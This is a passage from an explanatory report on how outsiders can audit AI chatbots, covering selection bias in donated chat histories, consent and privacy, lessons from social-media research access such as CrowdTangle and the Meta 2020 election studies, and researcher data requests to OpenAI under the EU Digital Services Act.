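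The 138,231 conversations collected by Karnam and colleagues seem more than sufficient, but they came from only 300 people, an average of 461 each. As with repeated questions, even a correlation of 0.05 between one person's conversations would make the whole collection worth only about as much as 5,800 independent ones:

138,231 / (1 + 460 × 0.05) ≈ 5,800

The true figure would be lower, because some donors had far more conversations than others. For harms that build up in one person over months, the number of people matters most. If a harm affects one user in 1,000, a random group of 300 users has a 26 per cent chance of including anyone affected.

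### Who donates

These calculations assume a random draw, which outsiders cannot make from ChatGPT's records. Volunteers decide whether to take part, and sometimes which chats to hand over. In this invented example, emotional conversations are five times as common among the donations as in the product as a whole:

| Kind of conversation | Share of all conversations | Share of donations | Harmful replies per 1,000 conversations |
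|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional | 10% | 50% | 5.5 |
| Other | 90% | 50% | 0.5 |

The true rate is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5, or 1 per 1,000. The rate in the donated conversations is 0.5 × 5.5 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 3 per 1,000. Collecting more donations in the same way would make the auditor more confident in this estimate without correcting it.

Weighting can correct this if the auditor knows the first column of percentages. Each emotional conversation counts as 10/50, or 0.2, and each of the others as 90/50, or 1.8, which gives the correct rate of 1 per 1,000. But if the auditor wrongly believes that 30 per cent of all conversations are emotional, the weighted rate is 2 per 1,000. Weighting also fails if donors differ from other users within a category. If people who had received a harmful reply were more willing to donate, and the rate in donated emotional conversations was 11 per 1,000 instead of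 5.5, the correct weights would still give 1.55 per 1,000.

The companies know the true shares, but Roy Chowdhury and Garimella note that OpenAI and Anthropic publish summary statistics about usage without the conversations behind them, so outsiders cannot check the figures. An auditor who weighted results by those figures would be relying on the company under audit.

*The Rise of AI Companions* found that survey participants who donated their Character.AI chats differed from those who didn't. Single people, longer-standing users and those who disclosed more about themselves were more likely to donate, while people who used the chatbot more intensively or had higher well-being were less likely to. The study used a Heckman selection model, which estimates each participant's probability of donating and adjusts the results for it. This can correct for differences between donors and non-donors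 in the survey, but not for differences between survey participants and users who never took part.

Fewer people take part each time researchers make a further request. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) recontacted people who had donated their ChatGPT histories in an earlier study. Of 2,884 eligible Prolific workers, 767 had completed that study and donated, and the follow-up collected 425 histories. Those 425 donors were 15 per cent of the eligible workers, who were already experienced in online work and regular ChatGPT users.

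Comparing the same people over time avoids part of the problem, because many of the traits that made them volunteer stay the same. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that expressive conversations became more common within individual users' histories as well as overall, so a changing mix of donors cannot fully explain the rise. An auditor could similarly compare each donor's chats from before and after a product update, though the result might not hold for other users.

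### Consent and the people in the chats

In the survey by Tran and colleagues, 82 per cent of 300 US ChatGPT users rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive. Even so, 47 per cent had discussed health or wellness with ChatGPT, and 35 per cent had discussed their personal finances.

Each participant then judged 30 short scenarios in which someone shared their ChatGPT conversations. The scenarios varied seven things, including who received the data, where, and for what purpose. Asking for consent, anonymising the conversations and removing personal details made sharing more acceptable. Acceptability did not detectably depend on whether the recipient was a hospital or a technology company, or whether the purpose was research or advertising. A university auditor therefore can't assume that people will trust a request simply because it comes from a university. However, the scenarios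 were imagined, and people may respond differently to a real request.

Consent also has to be specific enough for donors to know what they are giving. The form described in *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) told participants that the researchers wanted their full ChatGPT history, that a breach of confidentiality remained possible, and that they could withdraw at any time. The follow-up form for *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* was vaguer. It said that researchers might connect responses to "prior research records" through a coded identifier, but did not name the ChatGPT histories.

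Donors can consent only for themselves. Social-media feeds contain other people's posts, and the NYU centre argues that chatbot data avoids this privacy problem because OpenAI's terms give users ownership of both their messages and ChatGPT's answers. Even so, it may be unfair to share what a conversation reveals about somebody else. In the companion study, 19 per cent of user messages expressed distress with an outside cause, a category that includes trouble with bosses and parents. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella used a program that removed names and contact details on each donor's own computer before upload. A friend could still recognise someone from the events described, so stronger anonymisation matters.

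A company's failure can also put its promises about data at risk. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and put its platform up for sale, including users' chats. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) reported in *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* that the platform had more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The office was part of a coalition of 42 attorneys general who opposed the sale.

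*Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's privacy policy had told users, "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration." The states objected that the proposed sale contract did not limit how the buyer could use the chats or require it to honour deletion requests. The files also contained risk scores that Character.AI had given to users it had flagged. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the deal depended on a court order allowing the transfer without asking users for consent again. At the states' urging, the court ordered that a privacy ombudsman be appointed to review the sale, according to *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* (Giella, 2026).

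On 2 December, the company announced a winning bid of more than $32 million. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) describes the deal as "not a sale of user data to a data buyer", because the chats would move with the platform so that people could keep using their accounts. The deal excludes the accounts and data of users under 18. The court must still approve the sale, and hearings are scheduled for 7 and 8 December.

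Researchers who hold donated chats face a smaller version of the same problem, since projects end and staff move on. Karnam and colleagues promised not to share the histories with third parties and to delete them within three years of the project's end. WildChat's agreement allowed publication and set no deletion date, and users who later regret taking part cannot withdraw copies that others have downloaded.

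## What research access to social media showed

Volunteers can donate only their own chats, and the company keeps everyone else's. Social media researchers have long faced a similar imbalance. Facebook, Instagram and X (formerly Twitter) use recommender systems, which pick and rank existing posts for each user's feed, and the companies hold the records of who saw what. Researchers have tried to study these systems with free data tools, datasets prepared by a company, joint experiments, published code, and experiments run without the company's help.

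### Free tools that companies withdrew

CrowdTangle was a free tool for tracking how public posts spread on Facebook and Instagram. Engadget's *Meta killed CrowdTangle, an ‘invaluable’ research tool* reports that Facebook bought it in 2016 and trained academics and newsrooms to use it. Tens of thousands of people had access. In 2020 a New York Times reporter used its data for an automated Twitter account that listed the Facebook pages with the most engagement (likes, shares and comments). Right-wing commentators and news outlets regularly led the list, and Facebook executives objected that engagement doesn't measure how many people see a post.

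Meta shut down CrowdTangle on 14 August 2024, less than three months before the US presidential election. *Meta kills off misinformation tracking tool CrowdTangle despite pleas from researchers, journalists* (Ortutay, 2024) reports that researchers and nonprofits had protested. Researchers must apply to use its replacement, the Meta Content Library, and Engadget put the number admitted at "several hundred". Most journalists cannot apply. Some researchers said that searches that once returned hundreds of results now returned fewer than 50.

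Twitter's API used to let researchers collect public posts in bulk for free. The company moved to end free access in 2023, and according to Engadget only the best-funded institutions can now afford the data.

An AI company would find it harder to close its API than a social media company would, because developers pay for it. Auditors can use the API as ordinary customers, and anyone can open an account on the website. Access that a company provides as a favour, such as free research credits or early copies of a model, is most at risk. A company can also retire a model snapshot, after which nobody outside the company can repeat an audit of it. An auditor planning a two-year drift test should therefore rely on access that ordinary customers have, and save every reply.

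### An error that lasted 19 months

Social Science One was a partnership that gave academics data on which web addresses Facebook users clicked. In September 2021, The New York Times' *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (2021) revealed that the data covered only about half of Facebook's US users, because Facebook had accidentally left out everyone whose political leanings it could not detect. ETCentric's *Facebook Apologizes for Providing Researchers Flawed Data* (2021) credits Fabio Giglietto, an academic in Italy, with first noticing the flaw.

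Facebook had shared the flawed data set in February 2020. Gary King, a co-chair of Social Science One, said dozens of papers had relied on it, according to a news report quoted in Slashdot's *Facebook Admits It Sent Misinformation Researchers Flawed Data*. The omission made fake news look like a larger share of clicks than it was, so Facebook had a strong reason to find the error, but it failed to do so for 19 months.

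A chatbot company could make the same kind of mistake. Suppose it gives researchers a million conversations, but a faulty filter drops every user who has switched memory off. If 30 per cent of replies are flattering with memory on and 20 per cent with it off, and each group accounts for half of all conversations, the true rate is 25 per cent. The researchers will report 30 per cent, and collecting more data through the same filter would not correct the error.

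Chatbot auditors have no public posts to compare with the company's data, but they could use donated conversations instead. An auditor could ask the company to confirm that a dataset meant to cover every user includes the chats of ten consenting donors. If the dataset omits half of all users, the chance that it includes all of ten randomly chosen users is 1 in 1,024, so this check would almost certainly expose the gap unless donors tend to come from the included half.

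### The Meta election studies

During the 2020 US election campaign, Meta let outside academics experiment on live Facebook and Instagram feeds. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) describes the designs. Meta showed 14.6 million Facebook users an invitation to the project, and 193,880 of them (1.3 per cent) agreed to take part. The researchers changed what randomly chosen participants saw and surveyed them before and after the election. *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (2024) reports an experiment in which some participants left the platforms altogether. UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) discusses the newest study, on sources that repeatedly post falsehoods.

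| Change | Effect on use or exposure | Effect on attitudes and knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Newest posts first, with no ranking | Less time on the platforms; on Facebook, more untrustworthy and less uncivil content | No significant change in polarisation |
| No reshared posts on Facebook | Less political news | No significant change in polarisation; some loss of news knowledge |
| Fewer posts from politically like-minded sources on Facebook | Exposure to these sources fell by about a third | No measurable change on eight attitude measures |
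| Accounts deactivated for six weeks, for some of 19,857 Facebook and 15,585 Instagram users | Less political participation, mainly online | No significant change in overall knowledge for Facebook users |
| Posts from repeat spreaders of falsehoods removed, for half of nearly 16,000 users | Exposure in the targeted feeds fell by about 70 per cent | No measurable change on any of ten outcomes |

Guess and colleagues (2023) ran their chronological-feed experiment from 24 September to 23 December 2020. During that time Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's normal feed to limit false claims of voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that the published study did not report these changes, although the normal feed was its control condition.

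Guess and colleagues found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9 per cent lower in the normal feed than in the chronological one. Using a different Facebook dataset, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24 per cent after the election.

If the emergency changes caused the whole fall, did not affect the chronological feed, and lasted from 3 November to the end of the experiment, they covered 51 of its 91 days. By a rough calculation, they would then have lowered the normal feed's average share by about 13 per cent. Without them, that share would have been about 32 per cent below the chronological feed's, instead of 41 per cent.

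Jackson (2024) reports in *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* that Guess and colleagues stood by their process and results. They replied that they had described their findings more cautiously than Meta did, and their paper had acknowledged that a different ranking system might give different results. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute because Meta has never published the full list of changes with their dates. A leaked congressional memo that Jackson helped write describes 12 of the 63 changes. Meta withdrew some of those around the start of December and restored them after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January, so the control feed apparently changed again before the experiment ended.

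In *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023), Meta maintained that the outside academics in its 2020 US election research partnership had "full operational and intellectual independence" throughout. Michael Wagner, the professor who observed the project as its rapporteur, spent more than 500 hours in its meetings. In an interview with Hendrix (*Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, 2023), he called the studies rigorous and trustworthy but described their independence as "independence by permission".

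The academics took no money from Meta and had the final say over methods and interpretation. But Meta paid for the research, kept the raw data on individual users, and could refuse requests on privacy or legal grounds. It also turned down proposals to test newly invented changes to the feed. Former employees had told Wagner that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but probably wouldn't volunteer more. One academic had asked for data on who follows whom, and learned only after the paper was accepted that some network data had been available.

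A chatbot company could run a similar experiment by giving half of a group of consenting users a less flattering version for three months. It would probably keep updating the product during that time, as OpenAI repeatedly did with GPT-4o. A contract could require the company to keep each group's model snapshot fixed and to log every change to the filters, system prompt and other layers. The auditors could also ask for a few test accounts in each group and send them the same prompts every day, so they might notice an emergency change that the company had not mentioned. The academics working with Meta had no comparable way to detect such a change.

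### What X's code left out

On 31 March 2023, Twitter published much of the code behind its For You feed. Elon Musk, its owner, promised that anyone could now determine, "with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users". The software gathers candidate posts, predicts how likely the user is to like, reply to or otherwise react to each one, and adds up the predictions:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

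Here pᵢ is the predicted probability of a reaction, and wᵢ is the ranking weight that sets how much that reaction counts. In documentation published in 2023, a reply had 27 times the weight of a like. But outsiders could not calculate a real post's score, because the release left out the trained model that produces the probabilities.

X published a major update to its code in September 2025. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) started from the finished feed and traced each decision back through some 615,000 lines of code. They found 13 places where working code depends on something missing from the release. The missing pieces include the ranking models and the real values of 30 ranking weights, which are all set to zero in the published version. The release also omits the instructions given to Grok, X's language model, for labelling posts as spam or low quality.

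Bekavac and Mayer found that X's 2023 code multiplied the scores of accounts with a blue checkmark, which users can buy, by four for their followers and by two for everyone else. By 2025 those boosts were gone or were in code that no longer ran, but the checkmark was still an input to the ranking model. An outsider therefore can't tell from the code whether paying for a checkmark still increases reach. Bekavac and Mayer also found references to 36 settings in old code that the current feed never uses. An auditor who didn't check which code was active could have reported on mechanisms that X had abandoned.

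In January 2026 X published a rewritten system but again withheld the ranking weights "for security reasons". Researchers quoted in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) called the release "redacted" and noted that it lacked the trained model and the training data.

X went much further that August, when it released the working ranking weights and the code for training and running its model (Antipov, 2026, *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*). A like has a weight of 0.5, a reply 5 and a report −234. Each weight is multiplied by the predicted probability that the user will take that action, and a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like. If a user has a 5 per cent chance of liking a post and a 0.002 per cent chance of reporting it, the like adds 0.025 to the score and the report subtracts about 0.005.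 X added a correction explaining this the next day, after some readers had concluded that one report cancels out 468 likes. To reproduce a real person's feed, an outsider would still need X's records of that person's behaviour.

Code without a trained model would reveal even less about a chatbot, since most of its behaviour comes from training. But outsiders could check a chatbot's published instructions by sending it prompts. Researchers reading X's code had no way to run a test post through the live ranking model and see its score.

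### Experiments without the company

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, found a way to change people's feeds without X's cooperation. They built a browser extension that worked in four steps:

1. When a participant opened the For You feed, the extension intercepted the posts and sent them to the researchers' server.
2. A language model picked out the political posts and checked each for eight features, such as hostility towards the other party and support for undemocratic practices. A post with at least four counted as polarising.
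3. In one experiment, the server moved polarising posts far down the feed. In the other, it added more of them, taken from other participants' feeds because the researchers had no access to X's full stock of posts.
4. The participant saw the rearranged feed, while control groups saw their posts in X's original order.

The experiments took place in summer 2024, and 1,256 people completed them. Each lasted ten days, with no changes for the first three. Participants then rated their feelings towards the opposing party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who had seen fewer polarising posts were 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group (95 per cent confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). Those who had seen more were 2.48 degrees colder than theirs (0.17 to 4.79).

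Piccardi and colleagues equate each effect to roughly three years of change in American partisan feeling. Both intervals come close to zero, so the effects could be much smaller, but feelings moved in opposite directions in the two experiments, as predicted, which is reassuring. The result is compatible with the Meta studies, which changed the order of the whole feed or reduced broad categories of content, whereas the extension targeted hostile posts and the final survey came only a day after it stopped.

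A similar extension could remove the praise from a chatbot's reply before the user reads it. But the company's server would keep the original reply in the conversation, so the chatbot's next answer would follow on from text the user had never seen. The extension could instead add "do not flatter me" to every message, though that instruction might also change the chatbot's replies in other ways. Researchers can avoid both problems by building their own chatbot on a company's API, like the GPT-4.1 chatbot that Chu and colleagues studied. They can then assign people to different system prompts or models, but they are no longer testing the commercial product.

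### How chatbots differ from feeds

A post's shares and view count give some idea of how far it has spread. A chatbot writes each reply for one person in private, so outsiders have no public collection to sample and no view counts. *Grounding AI Policy* (Nicholas, 2024), a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a US digital-rights organisation, gives the example of children eating Tide Pods, a laundry detergent, after a TikTok trend. Researchers and journalists could see the trend and warn people. If a chatbot gave equally dangerous advice to a thousand children separately, outsiders might hear only about the cases that somebody reported.

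Missing usage data also makes a company's remedies hard to judge. In 2024, Google blocked Gemini from answering election questions, soon after researchers found that leading chatbots often got them wrong. Nicholas points out that nobody could tell whether the block stopped more misinformation than useful information without knowing how many people had been asking such questions.

Chatbot auditors can ask the system any question they like, which researchers studying social media feeds could never do. To learn how a feed treats posts about voter registration, a researcher has to set up accounts and wait for such posts to appear, whereas an auditor can ask a chatbot about the registration deadline in all 50 states in an afternoon.

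Memory reduces this advantage because auditors then need accounts with realistic histories, as they do for feeds. Advertising would reduce it too. Software that selects adverts for each user is a recommender system even if the adverts appear beside a chatbot's answer, and an auditor could not find out who sees which advert just by asking questions.

Feeds are also becoming more like chatbots. X's ranking now relies on a Grok-like language model, and Bekavac and Mayer quote Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, as saying the company is "working on merging LLMs with the recommendation systems" behind its products.

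Some researchers think the two industries also share a motive. Ruggero Lazzaroni, who simulates social networks at the University of Graz, told Engadget that AI companies optimise their models for engagement at the expense of truth and users' mental health. The thumbs-up score in OpenAI's 2025 update fits that description, but OpenAI withdrew the update within days. One episode cannot show that chatbot companies in general train for engagement as social media companies do. An auditor would have to examine each company's training records to establish whether it does.

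### Proposals for sharing chat data

Nicholas draws directly on social-media research to propose three ways for AI companies to share information about how people use their products.

The first is data donation, in which users release their own chats to researchers. Companies could add a "Share your data with researchers" option or an API for this, and lawmakers could protect researchers who build donation tools without a company's permission. Nicholas warns that companies would decide what such an API includes. An API can release too little to be useful for research, or so much that it is dangerous, as when the consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained Facebook users' data. When he wrote, ChatGPT let users download their chats, but Gemini, Claude, Microsoft's chatbot and Grok did not. Studies have since collected hundreds of ChatGPT histories without a special sharing option, though only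 from volunteers.

His second proposal is that companies publish statistics on sensitive uses such as health care and education, after asking experts in those fields what they need to know. This carries little privacy risk. But Facebook's error went unnoticed for 19 months even though researchers had the data, and a mistake in a published percentage would be even harder for an outsider to catch.

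The third is direct access to chat logs. Researchers could analyse the logs under technical safeguards, or the company could run analyses for them. The comparison with social media is weakest here. CrowdTangle covered public posts, whereas chat logs contain medical questions, business secrets and confessions, and Nicholas doubts that technical safeguards can always reduce the risk enough. Companies also have a commercial objection that hardly arises with feeds, since a competitor can train a model on another chatbot's answers. Researchers at Berkeley built the chatbot Vicuna by training an open model on 70,000 shared ChatGPT conversations for about $300.

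Even full logs would not always show what a user intended. Nicholas gives the example of a user who asks a chatbot to write an email demanding an unpaid sum. The user may be owed money or may be running a scam, and the conversation can look the same in both cases.

He also responds to a broader criticism from scholars of transparency, that disclosure achieves little when nobody has the power to act on it. He answers that lawmakers are already writing rules for AI and need to know which harms are common. That is a reasonable case for collecting the data, but a company can still end a voluntary programme, as Meta did with CrowdTangle. Access required by law would be harder to withdraw, and Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act already requires it of the largest online platforms.

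## Requesting data under the EU's Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 EU law, places its heaviest duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission, which enforces those duties, designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. ChatGPT is the first AI chatbot to come under these rules, as Schumacher (2026) reports in *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules*. From about January 2027, researchers will be able to ask a public authority to make OpenAI share data it would otherwise keep private. They cannot make such requests for Claude or the Gemini app.

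ChatGPT qualified with 159.1 million average monthly users, a figure that covers only people who use its web search. The companies supply these figures themselves, and the Commission publishes them without endorsing the method, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). OpenAI's help page, *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*, now gives 185.6 million for the six months to 30 September 2026. This is 54 per cent more than the 120.4 million OpenAI disclosed in October 2025, as quoted in Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026).

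OpenAI has four months to comply. The Commission's press release, *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (2026), puts the deadline in January 2027, while PPC Land puts it at the end of December. OpenAI must then assess and reduce systemic risks, publish a repository of its adverts, pay for yearly independent audits and give researchers data.

Systemic risks are society-wide harms that a service's design or use may cause. The DSA's categories include illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public security, minors and people's mental well-being. An error such as giving a voter the wrong deadline becomes a risk to an election when ChatGPT repeats it to voters across a country.

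### Does the designation cover plain chat?

Many ChatGPT conversations never involve a web search. When someone asks for an opinion on a business plan or describes a bad night, the model usually answers without one. It is unsettled whether researchers can request data on these conversations. The question matters most for audits of flattery and responses to distress.

Stan (2026) argues in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* that the designation covers only ChatGPT's search function, not plain chat. The DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets people search "in principle, all websites", which plain chat does not do. The user figure also counts only search use. Earlier designations support this reading. The Commission designated Snapchat for its social network, not its private messaging, and designated WhatsApp because its public broadcast feature, Channels,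 had 51.7 million users.

The Commission designated "ChatGPT" rather than "ChatGPT search", calling it a "hybrid service" that responds to prompts, "including by searching the web". *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) notes that the decision does not appear to separate the product's functions. It adds that OpenAI must assess risks from its service and its "related systems", which may include plain chat. According to the press release, the Commission can also investigate "any related system" where applicable.

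These arguments can be reconciled if search is the designated service and plain chat is open to scrutiny wherever it affects search. For example, when a voter asks about a registration deadline, ChatGPT may search the web or answer from its training data. A voter who gets an answer from training data has not used search, but how ChatGPT selects between the two is surely part of how the search function works. A researcher studying flattery in conversations that had no reason to involve the web would have a much weaker case for requesting data. Vermeulen and Lemoine expect many of these questions to be answered only as the Commission supervises OpenAI.

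### Two routes in Article 40

Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers two ways to obtain data. The first, in paragraph 4, covers non-public data, such as records of which links users opened. A national authority has to approve the project and the researchers, who are then called vetted researchers. They must belong to a research organisation, so a freelance journalist could not apply alone.

Paragraph 12 covers data that is "publicly accessible" on the service's interface. Researchers at nonprofits can request this data without belonging to a research organisation, and they apply directly to the company. According to Tech Policy Press' *In Critical Condition*, companies vet these applicants with their own forms. X's form has 11 required fields, while Meta's has 53 questions, including one about the applicant's date of birth. The detailed procedure that the Commission adopted in 2025 does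 not cover these requests, as the law firm Hogan Lovells notes, so its deadlines do not apply to them.

On a social network, paragraph 12 mainly concerns public posts. The closest equivalent in ChatGPT is a conversation shared by link. People shared some of these conversations by accident, so the fact that a researcher can open one does not necessarily mean they should use it.

The advert repository will be more useful. ChatGPT began showing adverts in Europe in August 2026, and PPC Land reports that the repository must list each advert's content, advertiser, targeting and reach, and keep this information for a year after the advert last appears. Auditors will not need anyone's approval to read it.

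A broader reading would include whatever ChatGPT search shows to anyone who asks. Anybody can ask about a registration deadline, so the answer and its links are arguably as public as a page of Google results. Some platforms comply with paragraph 12 by letting researchers collect pages from their sites automatically. If OpenAI had to do the same, auditors could automatically test the website without breaking its terms. OpenAI could object that each answer exists only once somebody asks for it and may depend on that person's account. The objection is weaker for a new account with memory switched off.

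In *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, a study of social media, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) went further and counted as publicly accessible everything a platform sends to the user's browser with a public post, even if the screen never shows it. Such hidden data can be valuable to chatbot auditors. For example, researchers used the code of Copilot's web page to date its block on election prompts. But Bekavac and Mayer were writing about posts from public accounts, and they point out that the DSA does not clearly define "publicly accessible data". In practice, platforms have been the first to interpret the term, and OpenAI will probably do the same.

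None of these readings gives researchers access to other people's private conversations. Researchers need to request data under paragraph 4 to learn what ChatGPT's users as a whole ask and click on.

### A vetted request from start to finish

Suppose a university team wants to know which sources ChatGPT search cites on questions about a national election in April 2027, and how often users open them. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), usually called the delegated act, sets the rules for the team's application for this data. It took effect on 29 October 2025.

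A research team has to tie its question to a systemic risk in the EU. The obvious choice is negative effects on elections and civic discourse. Another is harm to media pluralism, which the DSA lists among the fundamental rights, because people who read ChatGPT's summary may never visit the news site behind it. "Is ChatGPT biased?" would be too vague, since the authority could not tell which data the team needed to answer it.

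**The data.** The application must describe the data's format and scope and, where possible, the individual fields. OpenAI will have to publish a catalogue of its data to help applicants, but the catalogue need not be complete and researchers can ask for things it omits. The delegated act's examples of what they can request include individual users' exposure and engagement histories, data behind recommendations, results of A/B tests, and logs of changes to moderation systems. The team might ask for weekly counts, broken down by these fields:

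| Field | Reason for requesting it |
|---|---|
| Week, country and language | To compare the campaign with an ordinary period |
| Whether ChatGPT searched the web | To count election questions answered without sources |
| Websites retrieved and websites cited | To see which sources the system found but left out |
| Position of each link in the answer | To separate a source's appeal from its placement |
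| Number of times users opened each link | To measure how often people check the source |
| Model snapshot and dates of changes to search | To separate changes in the product from changes in the news |

A missing field can make the analysis misleading. For example, users might open 5 per cent of links in first position and 1 per cent of the rest, whatever the source. A newspaper that ChatGPT cites first in 80 per cent of cases would then have an opening rate of 4.2 per cent (0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1), while one that it cites first in 20 per cent of cases would have a rate of 1.8 per cent. Without the position field, the team would wrongly conclude that readers strongly preferred the newspaper with the higher rate.

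Counts reveal much less about individuals than conversations do, but OpenAI would first have to identify the election questions, probably with a classifier. If 1 per cent of searches concern the election, and the classifier catches 90 per cent of them but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest, 52 per cent of the flagged searches will be unrelated to the election. The team therefore also needs to read a random sample of a few hundred flagged and unflagged conversations, a small part of the request that is likely to be the most contested.

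**Necessity.** The team must explain why it needs the data and why a smaller request would not be enough. If the data are available elsewhere, it must justify the request, for instance by showing that the other source is unreliable. The team could send ChatGPT test questions to find out which sites it cites, but this would not reveal what real voters ask or which links they open, and donated chat histories would cover only volunteers. The team should still run the test questions, because a site that appears often in the tests but never in OpenAI's counts would suggest an error in those counts.

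The application must identify the risks to privacy and confidentiality and say how the team will limit them. Questions about an election can reveal political opinions, which EU data protection law treats as especially sensitive. The team needs a legal basis for handling this data and evidence that it has assessed the risks, such as a data protection impact assessment. It could propose receiving the counts as a file and reading the sample of conversations in a secure processing environment, a system where researchers can analyse data but not take it away. The system's operator must log access and provide enough computing power for the project.

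Each applicant must also prove affiliation with a research organisation, declare independence from relevant commercial interests and promise to publish the results free of charge. The application must disclose the project's funding, and a team using OpenAI research credits will probably be asked about them.

The team files its application through an EU web portal. Every member state has a Digital Services Coordinator, an authority that supervises online services established there. OpenAI's EU base is in Ireland, so the Irish coordinator, Coimisiún na Meán, decides whether to send OpenAI a "reasoned request", even if the team applies through its own country's coordinator. The request sets out the data to share, the conditions, and the start and end dates for access. The coordinator publishes a summary of each request, so later applicants can see what others obtained. OpenAI will also see the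 research topic, which is a good reason to ask for records from before the request as well as after it.

Under the *Digital Services Act* (2022), OpenAI has 15 days to ask for a data request to be amended, on the grounds that it does not have access to the data or that sharing them would seriously endanger the security of its service or confidential information such as trade secrets. OpenAI might reply that it does not record when users open links, or that a list of pages retrieved but not cited would expose how its search ranking works. It must propose an alternative, and could offer categories such as "newspaper" and "party website" in place of site names. Those categories would show whether ChatGPT relies on party material, but not which newspapers lose readers.

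The coordinator has to assess whether OpenAI has substantiated its claim, how likely and serious the harm would be, and whether the security conditions already address it. Under the delegated act, commercial considerations don't automatically justify refusing access, but they can justify stricter access conditions. If OpenAI disagrees with the decision, it can propose mediation at its own expense. The coordinator may decline, and if mediation fails, the decision stands. Either side can also go to court at any point.

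| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| The coordinator decides on the application | 80 working days, with extensions in justified cases |
| OpenAI seeks an amendment | 15 days |
| The coordinator rules on the amendment | 15 days |
| OpenAI proposes mediation | 5 working days |
| The two sides appoint a mediator and begin | 20 working days |
| Mediation ends | 40 working days |

If the team applied on 18 January 2027 and every step took its full time, the coordinator would send the request around 10 May and mediation would end around 8 September, ignoring public holidays, long after the election. Extensions, a court case or a late start date for access would add more time. Vetted access therefore suits a study of what happened during an election, and auditors who want to warn voters beforehand still have to test the website themselves.

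Once the data arrive, the vetted route has some advantages over the companies' own research tools. OpenAI must supply codebooks, change logs and other documentation that the team needs to understand the data. It cannot restrict standard analysis software or make the team delete data unless the coordinator wrote that condition into the request.

### What researchers have obtained so far

Most of the evidence comes from the public-data route, where companies have had longer to build their tools. Bekavac and Mayer tested two of these tools, the Meta Content Library and TikTok's Research API. They set up one sock-puppet account on Instagram before the 2024 US election and one on TikTok before the 2025 German election, had both follow political content, and saved everything the platforms sent to the browser. They collected over 4,000 posts, then searched for them with the research tools.

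| | Instagram | TikTok |
|---|---|---|
| Posts available to researchers | About 50% | About 75% |
| Data fields available for each of those posts | 42% | 17% |

The Instagram figure is out of date. For much of the study, Meta gave full access only to posts from accounts with at least 25,000 followers, which excluded 49 per cent of the posts that the test account saw. Meta later lowered the threshold to 1,000 followers and then, in November 2025, to 100, which would have excluded only 2.5 per cent. Meta made this improvement by changing its own definition of public data, and it could change that definition again.

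Most of TikTok's missing posts, by contrast, had probably disappeared from the platform altogether. By 4 March 2025, only 77 per cent of the posts that the account had seen were still online, close to the 75 per cent available to researchers. Political posts disappeared more often, with 54 per cent still online, compared with 79 per cent of the others. TikTok also requires researchers to refresh their data at least every 30 days and delete whatever has disappeared. Data requested from OpenAI could be similarly incomplete if users delete ChatGPT conversations before the company extracts them, so applicants should ask how long it keeps each kind of record.

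The field counts probably overstate the problem, since many fields sent to a browser are useless for research. But the fields missing from Meta's tool include some that appear to record fact-checks, content warnings and reduced distribution, so researchers could see a post without seeing what Instagram had done about it. The equivalent for a chatbot would be a set of answers with no record of which ones a filter had altered.

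Other studies found further gaps. *TikTok's Research API* (2025) reports that almost 10,000 adverts and videos from at least 1 per cent of creators were unavailable, and that the error messages did not explain why. *The Great Data Standoff* (2025) examined what data researchers could obtain about interference on TikTok in Romania's election, and found none on recommendations or moderation. Vetted researchers can now request both kinds of data. Democracy Reporting International (2025) found Meta and TikTok the most restrictive of the companies it compared. TikTok made civil-society researchers work in a closed system that checked every script and released only aggregated results.

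Getting approved is another obstacle. Too Long Didn't Read's *Big Tech Accused of Stonewalling European Social Media Researchers*, which reproduces a WIRED report, cites a tracker based on researchers' own reports in which TikTok had approved 11 of 13 applications and X had rejected 11 of 23. A researcher quoted there thinks the true rejection rate is probably higher. The numbers are too small to draw strong conclusions about either company.

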